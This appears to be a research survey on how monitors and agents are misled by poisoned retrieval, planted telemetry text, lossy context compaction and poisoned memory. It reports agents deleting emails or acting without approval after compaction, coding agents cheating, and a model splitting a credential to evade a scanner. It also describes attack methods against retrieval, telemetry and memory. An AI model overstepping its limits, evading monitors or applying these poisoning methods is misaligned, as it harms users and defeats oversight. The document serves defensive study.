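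None of these studies examined monitor evaluations, but the same fault could occur there. If the folder of transcripts given to a monitor still contains the correct labels or the verdicts from an earlier run, the monitor could score well by reading those files, without detecting anything. Whether or not it did so deliberately, its measured detection rate would not carry over to deployment, where nobody has labeled the transcripts in advance.

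## Retrieved documents and telemetry that monitors rely on

A monitor often needs to look up information beyond the transcript, such as the company's rules, reports of earlier incidents, or logs from the machine an agent worked on. Many people can usually edit the rules and reports, and the logs contain text that outsiders typed. Most of the measurements below come from question-answering systems, so applying them to monitors is an inference. The exception is a study of safety classifiers, which are themselves monitors.

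### From document to prompt

Before a RAG pipeline can search its documents, it splits them into passages, often of about 100 words, and stores an embedding of each passage in an index. For each question, it inserts into the prompt the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage *T* for a question *Q* as

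*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*T*))

where *f*_Q and *f*_T are the models that embed questions and passages (sometimes the same model). The pipeline computes *f*_Q(*Q*) afresh for each question but saves *f*_T(*T*), which depends on both the passage's wording and the embedding model. A change to either makes the saved embedding stale.

Suppose a page about passwords becomes a page about database access, and the pipeline updates the text but not the embedding. Searches about passwords still return the page, and searches about database access may miss it. If the pipeline adds the new version without deleting the old one, a search can return both versions.

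Replacing the embedding model affects every passage at once. The same position in an embedding means different things in different models, so comparing a new question embedding with an old passage embedding gives a meaningless score. If the new embeddings have a different length, the comparison usually fails with an error, which is safer because it exposes the fault. Both faults can be prevented by storing the embedding model's version and a hash of the passage with each embedding, and recomputing the embedding when either changes. These faults follow from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured how often they occur in real systems.

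Splitting documents into passages can also cause an error. If a rule and the sentence giving its end date fall into different passages, the search may return only the rule.

### Planted passages

Zou and colleagues first measured how easily an outsider can control an answer by adding documents. Their attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook." In the harder setting, the attacker cannot read the stored documents or query the retriever or the language model. When the attacker planted five passages per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the chosen questions.

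The store's size gave little protection because the model reads only the few passages closest to the question. A planted passage works only if the search returns it and the model treats it as true.

In that test the search returned five passages, so the planted ones could fill the whole context. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, made the task harder for the attacker by planting one document per question and having the basic search return ten. Korn compared four designs on 921 questions, all using the model GPT-5-mini:

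- **Plain RAG** makes one search and one model call.
- **Agentic RAG** lets the model decide what to search for and when to stop.
- **Debate** gives each document to a separate copy of the model, and the copies discuss their answers.
- **Recursive reading** lets the model write code to examine about 2,600 passages on the topic.

The last two columns below show how often each design gave the false answer. They count only questions that the design had answered correctly without the planted document and for which the planted document reached the model.

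| Design | Correct with no planted document | Deceived by a plain contradiction | Deceived by a crafted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive reading | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when nobody had planted anything, though Korn's version differs from the original.

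The plain contradictions also represent honest mistakes and outdated entries. Their success against plain RAG suggests that one wrong document can do serious damage even if it was written without skill. The crafted documents did better in most designs, partly because the models believed documents that claimed to be more current than the other sources.

Real document stores may be harder to poison than these tests suggest. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defenses and found that the attacks were much less effective on expanded versions of the standard datasets. More complex retrieval-augmented systems, including agents, remained vulnerable.

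### Defenses that count on a majority

Two well-known defenses compare the retrieved passages with one another. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, a July 2026 paper, explains that TrustRAG groups similar documents to find suspicious ones, then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining documents and its own knowledge. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and combines the answers, which works only if good passages outnumber planted ones.

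The number of planted passages also affects how well detectors work when they look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, set two such detectors to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage among the five retrieved, each detector caught 59 of 60 bad answers on one dataset. With five planted passages, neither caught any of the 96 bad answers. Five planted passages presumably look alike, so none stands out from its neighbors as a single one does.

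Dahal and Xiong also found that the scoring rule can change which defense looks best. They ran each question with and without planted passages, and with and without the defense. Let *P* be the share of questions on which the defense prevents a bad answer and *J* the share on which it introduces one. Its net benefit is

*N* = *P* − *J*

Dahal and Xiong tested their adaptation of TrustRAG on 100 questions with one planted passage each. It prevented 20 bad answers and introduced 20, but this count treated any answer that mentioned the false claim as bad, even if the answer rejected it. When they read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and only 6 of the introductions. A language model judge that counted only answers endorsing the false claim found 35 without the defense and 11 with it.

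On a second dataset, the ranking of two defenses depended on the scoring method. Text matching counted 46 bad answers for TrustRAG and 42 for a defense adapted from RobustRAG, while the judge counted 7 and 20. An evaluator who had saved only the text-matching scores would have picked the defense that the judge rated worse, so it is worth saving the answers too.

TrustRAG's effect on clean questions is unclear because the judge could not determine whether 147 of the 200 answers were correct. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence increased endorsements of the false claim from 35 to 61 on the first dataset.

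Defenses can also fail when attackers know how they work. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines three layers of defense and reduced the success rate of the published PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% on 100 questions, but it failed against an attacker who adapted to it. Layers that all judge the retrieved passages as a group tend to fail together. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get through when the misses are independent, compared with 10% when all three miss the same attacks. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) finds more broadly that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defenses that had appeared to work.

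For future work, *TriShieldRAG* suggests filtering passages by provenance before comparing them and limiting how many come from one source. Both are meant to directly reduce the number of planted passages, though someone with many accounts could pose as multiple sources.

### Safety classifiers that read harmless documents

A guardrail is a model that checks whether a user's request or another model's response is safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieved documents change a guardrail's verdict. The documents were passages from English Wikipedia, and nobody had planted them.

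She and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They collected 6,795 harmful requests and retrieved five passages for each. Every classifier judged each request with and without the passages. To test how the classifiers judge responses, they also generated 54,179 answers with eight models and compared judgments of the same answer with and without the passages.

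A flip is a changed verdict. On harmful requests, an average of 10.9% of verdicts flipped, ranging from 3% to 24% across the classifiers. On average, 72% of a classifier's flips replaced a correct "unsafe" verdict with "safe". Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, and about 90% of its flips were from "unsafe" to "safe". The passages therefore raised its miss rate on harmful requests by about 19 percentage points (21.6% newly missed minus 2.4% newly caught).

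Verdicts on responses flipped in 8.4% of cases on average. Of 150 flips labeled by hand, 64% were for the worse. The ranking of the classifiers also changed, with the smaller gpt-oss model second most stable on requests but least stable on responses.

One passage was enough to cause many flips, and further passages added few. Random passages also caused flips, but for most classifiers they caused fewer than relevant passages did. Using a different retriever changed the flip rates but not the overall pattern.

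On 1,569 safe requests, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. The passages appear to push verdicts toward "safe" for both safe and harmful requests. This reduces false alarms but also hides harmful requests, so an operator who tested the monitor only on harmless traffic might conclude that the passages had improved it.

Two simple fixes did little. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced flips by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for requests in three of the five classifiers, but in four of the five it increased the share of flips that were for the worse.

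A more direct fix is to show the classifier the request or response without the documents. The classifier would then miss any prompt injection in them, so the operator would have to scan the documents separately. The study tested only five classifiers and one collection of documents, and newer classifiers may be more stable. Since harmless text changed verdicts, planted text could presumably do more, but the study did not test that.

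### Planted text in telemetry

*Telemetry* is the information a computer system records about itself, including logs of events, measurements such as processor load, and traces that follow a request through several programs. Some companies use language model agents to read telemetry, diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations).

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could mislead such agents. Telemetry often includes text that users supply, such as the username from a failed login, so an outsider with no special access can put words into a log that the agent later reads as evidence.

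The tests covered three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two models and three kinds of harmful repair, such as replacing a program with an older version that has known security flaws. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of trials.

The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Both models are now far behind the best, so the figures do not show how today's agents would do. The rate also depended on the telemetry and was lowest, at 82%, for the hotel service, where outsiders could affect only the web addresses recorded in traces and the format garbled their text.

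In a separate test, ordinary prompt injections all failed, and the agent often recognized them as malicious. The successful attacks gave a plausible but false explanation of the fault, and they also got past three prompt injection detectors. A filter that looks for commands can easily miss a false statement of fact. Agents sometimes added true details about the system to the false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to a human reviewer.

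Pasquini and colleagues' defense, AIOpsShield, relies on the regular structure of telemetry. Before deployment, the operator sends a recognizable marker through every public input and finds where it appears in the telemetry. AIOpsShield then builds a template for each kind of entry that separates fields outsiders can fill from those the system writes. During operation, it replaces the outsiders' text with a neutral label, so a suspicious username in a failed login entry becomes "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused many errors. Human operators keep access to the original logs.

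When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks with this defense in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. The defense could still miss an input that the operator overlooked during setup or an entry without a regular structure. It also does not protect against planted content from another route, such as a malicious tool.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the attacks to also work against AI systems that investigate possible break-ins, since these monitors read the same kinds of logs. The defense should work there too, because an investigator can often do without the exact text in a user name field. The defense suits a monitor of AI conversations less well, because the free text is the evidence the monitor has to judge.

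Removing text does not reveal missing or invented records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events a program sent with those the analysis system received, checking whether one customer accounts for most of the reported failures, and auditing changes to the rules that define success. It illustrates these checks with an example but does not measure how well they work.

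### Outdated documents

A document store can mislead a model without an attacker, because facts change and old versions remain. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from such changes by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting in June 2024. Each of its 96,124 questions has a current answer and at least one outdated answer.

They tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompt included today's date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. For every result below, the model received one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant ones. For the last two columns, it also received one outdated passage. Where the percentages for a condition add up to less than 100%, the model gave no definite answer to the remaining questions.

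| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with outdated passage | Wrong with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 80.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 68.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 53.7% | 19.9% |

An outdated passage does more harm than an irrelevant one because it looks like an answer to the question. The extra length was not the cause, since increasing the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered the largest model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

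The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but in opposite ways for different models. The 70B model answered 88.0% correctly with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 40.8% correctly with the newest first and 61.7% with the oldest first. An operator who changed models without retesting the order could therefore lose accuracy even if the documents stayed the same.

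These models date from 2024, and stronger ones probably handle dates better. But the plain contradictions in Korn's tests misled GPT-5-mini about half the time in the simplest design. The outdated passages in *HoH* also came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they resembled the current passages more closely than many real outdated documents would.

### Recent documents and valid documents

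One remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a search engine that lowers a document's score as it ages. The share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a document containing the correct answer also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%.

The likely reason is that a document's age is only a rough guide to whether it still applies. Let *a* be the date a document took effect, *b* the date something replaced it, and *t* the date the question is about. A filter that accepts documents up to age *L* and a correct test of validity ask different things:

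filter: 0 ≤ *t* − *a* ≤ *L*  validity: *a* ≤ *t* < *b*

Suppose a monitor checks agents' actions against company rules and ignores any rule more than a year old. In December 2026, it would ignore a 2019 ban on copying customer data, even though the ban is still in force. It would also apply a March 2026 rule that the company replaced in June. The first error could hide a violation, and the second could hide a violation or raise a false alarm.

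The monitor also has to use the right *t*. If it reviews an April transcript in December, it should apply the rules in force in April. If its search always favored the newest document, the monitor would judge the agent by a rule that did not yet exist.

A date filter works best for information that changes on a regular schedule, such as daily prices or a weekly staff roster, because the information's age is then a good indicator of whether it is still valid. The filter works poorly for laws, policies and technical standards, which may stay in force for years and then change suddenly. Correcting a typo can also make an old page look new if the pipeline uses the date of the last change.

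Preferring new documents can also help an attacker, since planted documents are usually recent and can claim to replace older ones. The date should therefore come from the document store, not the document's text. Similarly, Shah and Kathrotia would have the harness supply source labels instead of taking them from the content.

A store that records both *a* and *b* can apply the validity test directly. When somebody uploads a new version of a document, the store can fill in the old version's end date automatically. When a separate memo overrides one paragraph of an older policy, the store can't do this unless somebody records the connection. Without that record, the pipeline can still retrieve both documents with their dates, so the monitor or a human reviewer can at least see the conflict.

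## Summaries that replace the full transcript

An agent can read the right rule and lose it a few hours later, when the harness compacts the conversation. Compaction usually works as follows:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the message history and starts compaction when the count nears the model's limit, often at 90% to 95% of it.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far.
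3. It removes the older messages and puts the summary in their place. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) usually stays, and some harnesses also keep the latest messages.
4. The agent continues from the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarizes a history that already begins with a summary.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a summary that replaces the full transcript as a prediction of what will be needed later in the session. Because the summary is a new text, it can also make an open question look settled or an important point look minor. Suppose a user tells the model not to email outsiders and then spends three hours on a spreadsheet. The model could summarize the spreadsheet work well but omit the email ban, which still applies.

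That summary is neither stale nor poisoned, and every sentence in it may be true. But the harness uses it in place of the full history, and it omits information needed to choose the right next action. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from agents, so conclusions about monitors are inferences except where a study tested monitoring directly.

### Violations before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) measured what agents do when a rule disappears in this way. Each test session began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of ordinary work and ended with a request that would break the rule. Five of the nine rules were company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, and four were safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. Seven models ran each task three times in each condition.

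| Condition | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| Rule given, then history compacted | 30% |
| Rule pinned outside the summary | 0% |

After compaction, the violation rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rules more often after compaction than when it had never received them (59% against 37%), and Chen suggests that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it. But the difference is between 16 and 10 violations in 27 sessions each, which could be chance. Across all the models combined, violations were still less common with a compacted rule than with no rule.

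Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points and violations of safety norms by only 6. Models tend to refuse to delete a production database even without being told not to, but they can learn of a $100 spending limit only from their context. A safety test that covers only widely shared norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

Policy violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the company policies with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model broke 93% with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 sessions, but the differences are large. An operator who tests an agent with one summarizer and deploys it with another has not tested the deployed system.

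Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% in the table applies to aggressive compaction. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. After four rounds of compaction, the violation rate reached 78%.

Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. The increase was 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. An outsider whose text reaches the agent can also deliberately make the summary more likely to omit a rule.

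### Pinning rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the rules in a separate buffer that compaction does not touch. After each compaction, the harness puts them back into the context word for word and checks that they are still there. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. Pinning did not make agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% with the same rule in the ordinary history.

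Pinning works only for rules that the harness can find and quote, and it doesn't settle who may change them. When a later message falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the rule, violations rose to 17%, and labeling the rule as the operator's reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that real changes need to reach the harness by a route outside the text that the model reads. That route would also help keep pinned rules current, because a rule goes stale if the user withdraws it and the harness keeps restoring it.

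### The 17% figure

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) starts from a reported incident in which the agent program OpenClaw deleted a user's emails after the user had told it to confirm before acting. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a short message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

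The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Based on the published counts, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so having the rule in context helped but did not guarantee that the agent followed it.

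Compactors kept an average of 17% of users' constraints in ConPACT, the paper's test suite. In its main test, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 constraints into the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted version still contained the constraint. They used 50 histories each for chat, tool use and research.

Results varied widely around the average. Two methods that shorten the history without writing a summary kept almost none of the constraints in this test. Retention with GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% in one setting to 98% in another. Constraints survived more often in shorter histories, and usually also when they came near the end or when the user repeated them or marked them as important, but none of these conditions made retention reliable.

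Wang and colleagues also tested behavior, using questions with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the constraint. After compaction, models chose that answer about 54% of the time, but guessing would give about 50%. They therefore calculate *effective retention*:

(*c* − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

Here *c* is the share of answers that obey the constraint after compaction, *c*₀ is the share when the model never received the constraint, and *c*₁ is the share when the constraint comes right after the compacted history. A value of 0 means that the constraint had no effect after compaction, and 1 means that compaction did not weaken its effect.

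The proposed remedy resembles pinning but adds a step to find the rules. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraints into a list, which the harness adds to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, the share of answers that followed the constraints rose to between 93% and 96%, and effective retention was at least 0.957. Because the small model reads only users' messages, it would miss a policy that arrives in a document or a tool's output. Constraints that a harness extracts into lasting memory can also persist beyond the session they were meant for.

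### Shortening and omission

Neither result shows whether the harm comes from losing the rule or from losing context in general. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a September 2026 paper from the Chinese company Tencent, separated the two by controlling what the summary contained. In one task, an agent had to restore a failing service and could prepare a return to an older version, but had to wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out. Five models worked on four such tasks, with 100 runs in each condition:

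- with the full history, no run crossed the boundary
- with a summary that kept the rules, no run crossed it
- with a summary that omitted the rules, 87% of runs crossed it

The tasks, tools and time pressure were the same throughout, so shortening by itself did no measurable harm. With no violations in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% or 4%. The 87% is also high because Ying and colleagues chose four tasks on which agents had often failed. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the rate without the rules was 62%.

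In an earlier part of the study, runs without the rules caused no violations when the environment offered no way to carry out the forbidden action. When there was a way, violations occurred in 55% of runs without the rules and 9% of runs with them. Blocking the action outside the model therefore protects against both a bad summary and an agent that ignores a rule it can see.

The three papers can be compared by whether the rule was still visible when the agent acted.

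| Experiment | Rule in full history | Rule in summary | Rule missing from summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 0% | 8% | 37% |
| Ying and colleagues, four tasks | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Chen's last two figures come from five of the seven models and pool ordinary compaction with simulated attacks. The values in the last column differ so much partly because the forbidden action was a more natural next step in some tasks than in others. Ying and colleagues also removed the rules on purpose, so their study shows the effect of omitting rules but not how often real summarizers omit them.

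### Why benchmark scores can hide the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., October 2026) tested whether compaction lowers stronger models' scores on long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program. The harness compacted at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. With the earliest compaction, the score for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the paper task but did not fall on the programming task.

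They argue that this is because these benchmarks set one fixed goal and let the agent save its work on disk. After compaction, the agent can open its files and see what it has built. But the files don't record what the agent must not do, and the score usually doesn't measure whether it broke those rules.

The first message in the programming benchmark contains three rules against cheating, which forbid copying the original program, accessing the internet and building on top of the original. Despite instructions to keep lasting constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65.

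About 69% of rules survived one compaction and about 36% survived ten. If every compaction had lost rules at the same rate as the first, less than 3% would have survived ten. The gap is probably because models differ in how many rules they drop. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules and never lacked all three, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73. The GPT models also compacted very often, so they probably wrote a larger share of the later summaries, which may explain part of the apparent decline.

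The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even cause rules to be left out, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another judged whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81%, or 75.5% according to a second judge. The losses were very uneven:

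| Kind of constraint | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

These figures are much better than ConPACT's 17%, which Salle and colleagues cite under the name CompInt. The real sessions used different models and a different harness. More than a third of their constraints also described the product itself, which any useful summary has to mention, whereas ConPACT inserted a single sentence into a long history about other things. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate for today's coding agents, but losing more than a third of the instructions about what not to touch is still serious. The study did not measure how often agents later violated the lost instructions.

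### Permissions that a summary adds

A summary can also contain rules or permissions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared agents' summaries with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In one small model's summaries, 1.2% contained invented or exaggerated restrictions and 0.1% contained false permissions. For another small model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because readers checked only the summaries that a simple filter had flagged.

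In one case, a person approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four replays. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any replay. Across 30 summaries with false permissions, the same edit reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 replays, and the agent took none when it had the full history. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 replays.

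False permissions are rarer than lost rules but may be harder to notice, because a reader of the summary sees an explicit approval. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that in 29 of 35 failed runs, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. It proposes checking each entry against the original history and removing unsupported ones, which catches invented approvals but cannot restore a missing rule.

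### The case for compaction, and for masking instead

Compaction lets an agent keep working after its context fills up, and it makes each later model call cheaper. An agent that keeps the full transcript may still not follow its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models remembered instructions less well on long runs until it trained them to do better. Chen checked whether an agent still obeys a rule in a long uncompacted history, but used only 5,900 tokens, far fewer than a day's work produces.

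*Masking* is a less drastic way to save space. The harness replaces old tool outputs, such as file contents and test logs, with a placeholder and leaves the other messages alone, so no model has to decide what matters. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Lindenbauer and colleagues, in which agents solved as many SWE-bench Verified tasks with masking as with summarizing, at lower cost. Both methods in that comparison kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it.

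Masking should protect a rule in a user's message but would remove one in a tool's output, such as a policy the agent had looked up. It also only postpones the problem, since the rest of the transcript keeps growing. Salle and colleagues therefore combined masking with summaries. On the paper task, the combination scored about the same as summaries alone, and none of their alternatives clearly beat ordinary summaries on any benchmark. Because task scores do not separate the methods, there is reason to choose between them by how well they preserve rules.

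Woolford and Suzuki tested whether an agent keeps to a decision it has already made. They found a real session in which an agent had worked out how to fix a copy-and-paste problem. After compaction it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the first approach was impossible. They restarted the session many times from just before that compaction:

| Method | Runs that kept to the original plan |
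|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Their own tool, which keeps all user messages and the agent's visible text | 24 of 35 |
| Ordinary summary | 13 of 35 |
| Another rule-based tool, which keeps less of the text | 12 of 35 |

Keeping the agent's own words in order seems to have helped. Avoiding a model-written summary was not enough, because the other rule-based tool did no better than the summary. The evidence comes from one decision in one session, and the best compactor was the researchers' own, although they registered their main tests in advance and scored the runs blind. A monitor that has read the agent's earlier reasoning, but does not know that a compaction came before the agent's false statement, could mistake that statement for deception.

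### Monitors that read summaries

Monitors have limited context, as agents do, and some are designed to read summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for monitoring how its model Claude is used to operate computers. Some abuse of this ability is visible only across many interactions. For example, a request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers.

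A model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's aim and any real-world results. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report that rates the harm and cites typical interactions. Staff read the worrying reports and open the interactions behind them.

The monitor can therefore reason about patterns that are not visible in any single interaction. It can also report harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically cover. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that the same technique increased the share of malicious computer tasks that monitors detected, with a larger gain for the newer of two models. That measure does not count false alarms.

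There is less evidence on what the summaries miss. Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The importance of the remaining 2% depends on the kind of harm. If omissions were independent, the chance of missing all five suspicious interactions from a click farm would be 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, so the click farm would almost certainly show up. A single destructive action would be missed 2% of the time. The risk could be higher if summaries of harmful interactions are worse than average, but Sumers and colleagues do not give separate figures for those.

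The researchers write that the quality of reports on whole users is harder to measure. Reviewers checked the underlying interactions when they agreed that a report pointed to possible abuse. This exposes false alarms but not abusive users whose reports looked innocent. The researchers also compared the harm ratings with human judgments but published no numbers.

Some summaries leave out evidence on purpose. *Hodoscope* (2026), a system for finding unusual agent behavior, reduces each action to two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. Its prompt excludes the content of successful outputs so that the same action in two projects produces nearly the same summary. This makes unusual actions easier to spot, but an agent that opens a settings file and finds a password may get the same two lines as one that opens a harmless file.

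OpenAI describes a case in which a scanner had blocked one of its models from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a monitor needed to see the details of the steps and connect them. A summary that described the steps as ordinary programming would have removed the clue. But the model openly stated its purpose in its reasoning, and a summary that included the reasoning could have preserved it.

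The most useful experiment would give one monitor the same runs in full and in summary, and compare how many problems it catches in each. Chu tried a small version in which models looked for unsupported rules and permissions in an agent's reasoning, summary, actions or all three. Their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The monitors were small models and the labels were imprecise. Because the monitors failed even with all the material, the test does not show how many more problems a capable monitor would miss by reading only the summary.

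Until someone runs that comparison, the studies of agents offer some indirect guidance. If compaction drops a rule from the agent's context, a monitor that reads only that context loses the rule too. In the inbox experiment, such a monitor would have seen an agent carrying on with its task. The harness can prevent this by giving the monitor the pinned list of rules. It can also save the full history to disk before each compaction. Salle and colleagues found that such a copy did not improve agents' scores, but a monitor could use it to look up what the summary left out.

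The monitor also needs a summary written by a separate model instead of the agent's own summary. Chu cites a test by Remedios and colleagues in which a coding agent playing an attacker could invent facts in its compaction summaries because no monitor read them.

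## False and outdated entries in agent memory

A compaction summary usually matters only until the session ends, but an agent's memory can affect its work for months. Some companies already try to exploit this persistence. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

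Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind ("over 50" in the page's summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses. Free tools let any website add such a button.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft published no figures on how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the entry, or whether any recommendation changed. In a demonstration with a fictional website, an assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. But Microsoft writes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behavior reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

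Security organizations treat the problem as a distinct risk. MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists it as a form of context poisoning. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Memory and Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its 2026 top ten for agentic applications (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026, *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*).

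### From web page to trusted memory

A memory goes through a cycle of four steps. The agent, or a separate program called a memory manager, records something from the current session. A model merges the new material with other notes, often rewording it. In a later session, the harness retrieves the entries that seem relevant, and the agent acts on them.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the cycle with two equations:

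*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

In the first session, *U* is the user's request and any attached document, and *W* selects what to add to the memory *M*. In the later session, *R* retrieves entries that suit the new request *U′*, and the model *G* produces the answer or action *y*. *U′* does not include the document, so the agent has to rely on whatever *W* kept.

An agent may trust a memory more than the web page it came from because the memory may not record its source. Suppose a forum post claims that a company lets its staff send files to a certain outside server. While the agent reads the post, the harness can mark it as untrusted, and the forum page is in the model's context. But the saved note may say only "The company allows uploads to this server." A week later, the harness places the note beside the user's real preferences, and a filter for suspicious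 web content finds nothing because the session contains no web page.

### What two agents saved and acted on

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which text enters an agent's memory:

- an explicit instruction to remember something, which may come from a document the agent reads
- a standing rule in the system prompt to save useful information
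- compaction, when the harness turns part of the history into lasting notes
- the agent's own decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure

They attribute the danger to nine weaknesses. Two are in the models, which do not reliably separate instructions from data and lose track of which source supplied what. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and do not tell the model to treat sources differently during compaction. The other five are in the surrounding system:

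- nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself
- trusted and untrusted text share one context
- outsiders can influence when compaction happens
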